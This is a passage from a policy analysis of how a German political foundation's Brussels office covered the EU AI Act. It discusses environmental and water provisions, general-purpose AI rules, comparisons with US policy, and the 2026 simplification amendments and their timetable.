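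On Annex XI, Laranjeira de Pereira objected that the duty covers only general-purpose AI, leaves out water, minerals and electronic waste, and doesn't require companies to keep tracking consumption once a model is on the market. The last point is debatable, because the annex requires the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" and doesn't limit this to training. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study for the Commission on how to measure energy in both training and everyday use, which could lead to an energy label for AI. Developers must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it, which may be a more serious weakness that he didn't mention.

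He dismissed the codes of conduct because earlier voluntary codes in the EU had worked badly, citing the code on disinformation. That code is still voluntary, but since July 2025 regulators have used it as a benchmark for whether large platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. A voluntary code on AI and the environment could gain similar force, but only if the EU first created a binding duty for it to support.

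Two provisions make the final Act slightly greener than Laranjeira de Pereira's account suggests. Providers of high-risk systems must report incidents that cause serious harm to the environment. By August 2028, the Commission must also review progress on energy-efficiency standards for general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are necessary. Neither provision reduces energy use today. Zuzanna Warso and Kris Shrishak reached much the same verdict as Laranjeira de Pereira six weeks after him in *Hope* (2024), which describes the Act's position on AI's environmental impact as "hope".

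### Would Parliament's version have worked?

Laranjeira de Pereira treated Parliament's text as the opportunity the EU missed. Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger (2023), in *The European Parliament’s amendments to the AI Act*, were more critical of it, although they wanted negotiators to keep as much of it as possible. They considered its rules on measuring energy and resources technically feasible and proportionate. But most of the binding rules applied only to high-risk systems, and the high-risk list was designed around dangers to people, even though an AI system can damage the environment without threatening anyone's rights. Their examples include a driverless car that circles the block while its owner shops, because this is cheaper than parking, and farming software that recommends too much nitrogen fertiliser.

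They also pointed out that the principle in Article 4a applied to all AI but had no binding requirements behind it. They proposed extending the rules to AI that controls industrial plants and water facilities and giving civil society groups the right to sue and to obtain data.

Parliament's text would not have covered some of Laranjeira de Pereira's examples either. He wrote about illegal gold mining on Yanomami land in the Brazilian Amazon, and about a Google data centre planned for Cerrillos, in Santiago, that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Local activists went to court, first to get information about the project and then to have construction suspended. Parliament's amendments might have produced better figures on resource use, but they would not have regulated a Chilean data centre or a Brazilian mine. He seems to have recognised this, since he also called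 for stronger national laws and for international cooperation against illegal mining.

### From energy to water

Two weeks later, the office published his companion piece, *The sustainability of AI beyond regulation* (2024), about national AI strategies, the plans in which governments say how they will promote AI. He distinguished between using AI to help the environment and making AI itself less harmful to the environment, and argued that governments had concentrated on the first. Germany's strategy, for instance, encouraged systems that cut greenhouse gas emissions, though it also raised the question of whether AI needed better environmental rules. The strategies of Brazil and Chile did not list high resource consumption among AI's risks, even though both countries supply raw materials to the digital industry.

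He wanted governments to put data centres where water is plentiful and the available energy does the least damage, and to make hardware last longer through repair. He also suggested funding community uses of AI, and mentioned Indigenous leaders in Brazil who had asked for drones to patrol their land against illegal miners. He wrote that his proposals "might merely mitigate, but not solve" the problem. Even wind farms have affected access to water for Quilombola communities, the descendants of escaped slaves in Brazil.

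In their 2025 commentary *AI wants our water*, Friederike Rohde and Paz Peña cite a Greenpeace estimate that data centres will use 664 billion litres of water a year by 2030, up from 239 billion in 2024. The AI Act does not mention water, as they point out, but the "other resources" in Article 40 could include it. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive does require data centres to report their water consumption, but only those inside the EU.

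The foundation's Water Atlas, which Rohde and Peña cite, explains the omission in its chapter on data centres, *Digitalisation* (2025), by noting that the Act regulates AI products and not the infrastructure that runs them. This suggests that rules on water would fit better in laws on data centres than in an amended AI Act. Rohde and Peña doubt that reporting is enough, because making a technology more efficient often leads people to use more of it. They would rather ask how much AI is sufficient, and who should decide on new data centres that depend on local water.

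Some of the numbers in these pieces are unreliable. Rohde and Peña say the 7.6 million litres of water that Google planned to use each day in Cerrillos roughly equalled the district's annual use. The district has about 80,000 residents, so that is 95 litres each, perhaps a day's supply. They presumably meant that Google's annual use would equal the district's. The Water Atlas estimates that ChatGPT uses half a litre of water to answer 20 to 50 questions, or 10 to 25 millilitres per question. In August 2025, Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini model uses 0.26 millilitres, excluding the water used to generate the electricity.

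### General-purpose AI during the trilogue

The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised EU legislators. How to regulate such models became one of the hardest questions of the trilogue. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the models to codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. The German government at the time included the Greens.

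The Brussels office published very little on this. On 8 September 2023 it republished *Ethics of communicating with generative AI chatbots*, by Jeffrey Chan, from an essay collection by the foundation's Hong Kong office. Chan mentions the AI Act only to say that legislators had amended it to cover generative AI but had not yet ratified it. He writes mainly about how people should use chatbots. He thinks it was acceptable for an innocent driver to have a chatbot organise the facts for a letter contesting a parking fine, but argues that a guilty driver who wanted to express remorse should find the words without help.

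Chan makes two proposals about regulation. He wants chatbots to show users how much energy they consume, as a smart meter does at home, so that people might cut unnecessary use. This goes further than Annex XI, which doesn't require energy use to be disclosed to users. He also suggests that a democratically elected group should monitor prompts with serious public consequences, because nobody can foresee everything a powerful system might do to carry out an instruction. He doesn't explain how this group would find the relevant prompts among millions, or how the monitoring would affect users' privacy.

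The other relevant piece, Drew Mitnick's *What Europe should know about the new US AI policy* (2023), came from the Washington office and appeared on the Brussels site in November, during the trilogue. Mitnick discusses fake nude images and election disinformation made with generative AI. He warns that labels on synthetic content won't solve the problem, since much of that content will remain unlabelled. He also says that the EU and the United States need to pay more attention to AI's environmental harms. He takes no position on what the Act should require of companies that develop AI models.

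There is no known article from the Brussels office about those companies' duties from the trilogue period, and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's listing for mid-December 2023 to February 2024 has nothing on the political deal. The head office in Berlin did publish a German conference report in February 2024, *KI: Immer größer, statt grüner?* ("AI: ever bigger instead of greener?"), on the potential and risks of complex AI models.

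A presentation by Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the Act, summarises the two levels of duty in the final text. All developers of general-purpose models must produce technical documentation and give the companies that build on their models the information they need to comply, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the few models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The office published analysis of only one of these duties, documenting energy use, and did so after the negotiations had ended.

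The office paid more attention to large models once the EU began planning to subsidise them. In *What the European Commission’s focus on AI industrial policy means*, published in December 2024, Frederike Kaltheuner warned that public investment in large-scale AI could undermine the EU's climate goals and mostly benefit the companies that already dominate the market. She wanted governments to attach climate and labour conditions to the funding, which would put pressure on developers without changing the AI Act.

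## How did it compare the Act with US policy, and what has it said about the retreat from regulation?

Three pieces on the Brussels site compare the AI Act with US policy. The foundation's Washington office published all three first. They appeared on the Brussels site between 2022 and 2026, and their subject changed from EU-US cooperation to the weakening of rules in both places.

Jessica Newman, who leads the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, thought people exaggerated the differences. She explained why in *Artificial Intelligence*, an interview that Ekaterina Venkina, a media fellow of the foundation, conducted for the German trade publication BigData-Insider. It ran in November 2021, and the Brussels office republished it on 2 February 2022.

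Newman didn't consider the draft Act "an extreme regulatory proposal", since it left most uses of AI to voluntary guidelines. The United States was also more regulated than its reputation suggested. Some American cities had already banned their police from using live biometric surveillance, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, had indicated that its rules covered AI products. The EU and the US had also just set up a Trade and Technology Council, partly to coordinate on standards.

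Newman was right about the Act, which still imposes almost no new requirements on most AI, but her American examples were weaker. The White House was preparing a "Bill of Rights" for AI, which she thought might lead to procurement rules or new laws, but it came out in October 2022 as non-binding guidance. The risk management framework she expected from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary too. She named the difficulty of holding developers to ethical standards as a key weakness, and neither document did much to address it.

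Drew Mitnick compared the Act with President Biden's executive order of October 2023 in an analysis for the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The order banned no uses of AI, but it required companies with some of the most powerful systems to give the government their safety test results. Otherwise it relied on studies, non-binding standards and the existing powers of many separate agencies, so Mitnick expected implementation to vary. He still thought the EU and the US had "more in common than not on AI".

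He wanted them to develop enforcement tools for AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the climate. He also wanted them to help more women and people from the Global South take part in developing AI, since countries there were already using it but had little influence over policy. Mitnick noted that an executive order couldn't commit new money to development aid. He didn't mention that the next president could cancel the order, which was a more serious limit. Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

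After that, writers on the Brussels site treated Washington less as a partner. In a column the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published that month, Jan Philipp Albrecht, one of the foundation's presidents, described the United States as becoming an open opponent of Europe's platform rules. In September 2025, Mitnick himself, writing with Teresa Eder, argued that Canada and Europe needed "a firewall against US tech coercion", the title of their commentary on the foundation's site.

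### Al Mutawaly's case against deregulation

In the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, Sophie al Mutawaly argued that the EU and the US were now both retreating from regulation. The Brussels office republished her analysis in February 2026, with a note that it didn't necessarily reflect the office's views. She seems to have written it in December 2025, because she says Trump signed an order "last month" that dates from that November. Parliament and Council had not yet agreed on any changes to the Act.

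Her main American evidence was an executive order of 11 December 2025 against state laws on AI. It set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and limited federal funding for states whose rules conflicted with the administration's policy. Laws on child safety and data centres were exempt. She objected that the order set deadlines for challenging state laws but none for the national framework meant to replace them. She also thought rules on finished products came too late, because protection had to start with the choice of training data and built-in limits.

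Many legal experts expected court challenges to the order because only Congress can override state law in this way, according to *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank in Washington. The order could still discourage states from passing new laws. But some state politicians remained interested, and a bipartisan group of them visited Paris and Brussels that same month, according to GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*. Al Mutawaly's account of an American retreat therefore fits the federal government better than the states.

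In the EU, she was concerned about the Digital Omnibus. She accepted that simplification was "not necessarily a bad idea" but feared that this version would weaken the Act and let companies train AI on more of Europeans' personal data. It might also bring more data centres, with environmental harm for the people living near them. She wrote that big technology companies had lobbied heavily for the package, and quoted Geese as saying it would dismantle Europeans' protection for the benefit of American tech giants.

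Al Mutawaly rejected the idea that rules necessarily hold back innovation. She argued that people are more likely to adopt products they trust, and that rules on the environment and car safety had led to better technology. Unlike Mitnick and Eder, she still hoped that the EU and the United States would set standards for AI together.

### What the EU changed

The Digital Omnibus contains two bills, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other data laws. The European Commission explained its plans for the AI Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but standards, guidance and many national authorities weren't ready. The Commission wanted to start the duties only after confirming that standards or other support existed,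 with a final deadline in case the standards or support took too long.

Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

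| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Depends on standards or other support, with a final deadline | Fixed dates |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Governments encourage it; companies lose their general duty | Companies must support it but needn't guarantee any level |
| Registering systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
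| Using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Extended to all AI | Extended to all AI, where strictly necessary |
| Time for existing AI generators to start marking their output | Six months | Four months |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the Act | Moves to machinery law, which must get similar requirements by August 2028 |

The fixed dates for high-risk systems are those the Commission had proposed as final deadlines. Companies therefore got the longest delay proposed, but the duties will now start even if the standards are still missing.

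A company whose software is on the high-risk list can sometimes conclude that the software poses no significant risk, which exempts it from the high-risk duties. The company must then register this conclusion in a public database. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), credits civil society with saving this rule. But the database will no longer include a summary of the company's reasons or the countries where the system is available. Authorities can still request the full assessment, while journalists and campaigners will have less information.

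### Which duties apply from which date?

Some duties have applied since 2025 under the original timetable in the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024). The amendments changed several of the later dates, which Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also sets out. Everything up to 2 December 2026 now applies:

| Date | What starts to apply |
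|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of output by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
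| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for older AI in large EU databases, such as the Schengen Information System |

The delay could have effects long after 2027, because a company that starts selling recruitment software before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies sixteen more months to qualify. ECNL expects some of them to rush systems that don't comply onto the market.

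### The case for simplification

The Commission estimated that its changes to the Act would save businesses and public administrations between €297 million and €433 million. It did not estimate what people might lose while they waited for protection. It described the amendments as "technical in nature" and expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, so it did no full impact assessment. Both ECNL and the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticise the lack of a full assessment.

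Much of the political pressure came from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, in which the former Italian prime minister argued that overlapping and inconsistent digital rules were holding back European companies. EU leaders asked for action on his report that October and called for a "simplification revolution" in November, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. In a speech in September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules only, until the EU better understood their drawbacks. Al Mutawaly writes, not quite accurately, that he suggested pausing the Act until AI's threats were clearer.

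The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private German foundation, made a more limited case. *Simplifying with Responsibility* summarises its study by Philipp Hacker, Robert Kilian and Jana Costas. They recommended rules better suited to each sector, fewer duplicate assessments, simpler documentation and more help for small companies and civil society groups. They argued that simplification should make duties clearer without reducing protection. They relied on fifteen interviews and a workshop, which are enough to identify practical problems but not to show how common they are. They had support from the German AI Association, an industry group.

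Al Mutawaly and the Bertelsmann study both appeal to trust, but she thinks it comes from knowing that products are safe and respect people's privacy, while the study expects it to come from clear responsibilities and consistent procedures. Neither cites evidence that either kind of rule makes people use AI more. The two views are compatible up to a point, since a requirement that nobody knows how to meet protects few people. The missing standards are therefore a fairly good reason for delaying the high-risk duties, but not for putting less information in the public database.

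### Which of her warnings came true?

Al Mutawaly was right about the delay. Her fear of a watered-down Act has partly come true, because the duty on AI literacy is weaker, the database is less informative and the Act no longer covers machinery directly. But the risk levels, the original bans and the fundamental rights impact assessment survived, and lawmakers added two bans. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the Act still overregulates high-risk AI and the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The word "deregulation" fits some of the amendments but is misleading for the law as a whole.

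Her claim that big technology companies would benefit is less convincing for the AI Act than for the data bill. Companies that sell high-risk systems gain from the delay, but the amendments didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to the largest AI developers. The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the biggest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises and impose fines. Much will depend on its staffing. The Commission estimated that its proposed version of these tasks would need 53 full-time posts, only 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

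Some evidence supports her point about lobbying. ECNL reports that the Commission invited mainly companies to the "reality check" meetings it held while preparing the package. This shows that business had better access, but not that lobbying caused the delay, which the late standards could also explain.

Her warning about personal data concerns the other bill, the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and Council were still negotiating when ECNL wrote in May 2026. The Council planned an update on it for 1 December, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), from the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber. The Commission's draft would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest", and would narrow the definition of personal data. ECNL warns that this could weaken the AI Act indirectly, because some of the Act's rules depend on whether a system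 profiles people, and a developer that claims to hold no personal data could deny profiling anyone.

The environmental harm is harder to judge. The amendments don't regulate data centres or change the duty to document a model's energy use.

### Karen Hao and Alexandra Geese in Brussels

On 22 April 2026, about two weeks before the deal on the AI Act, the Brussels office hosted Geese and the American journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Empire of AI meets European democracy* (2026) announced a discussion of how the EU could build on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms, to develop AI that protects workers and serves the public. The office's summary of the recording lists Hao's main concerns as concentrated power, the extraction of data and technology that outpaces oversight.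 The summary refers to "emerging frameworks on trustworthy AI" but doesn't name the AI Act or mention the plan to amend it.

Elsewhere that spring, Hao made an argument broader than any one law. At a parliamentary breakfast in Berlin in May, she compared the large AI companies to colonial empires that took land, resources and labour while promising progress, according to SCRIPTS (2026), a Berlin research cluster. Announcing an earlier webinar with Hao, Alexandra Geese (2026) quoted her as saying that she objects to Silicon Valley's way of developing AI, not to AI itself. On this view, a delay to the high-risk duties matters less than who owns the models and data centres.

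The office's next digital piece, on 29 May, was also about Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It was an interview with Rebecca Lenhard, the Greens' digital policy spokesperson in the Bundestag, on how Germany and Europe could strengthen their digital sovereignty. The office is not known to have published anything on the final amendments to the AI Act.
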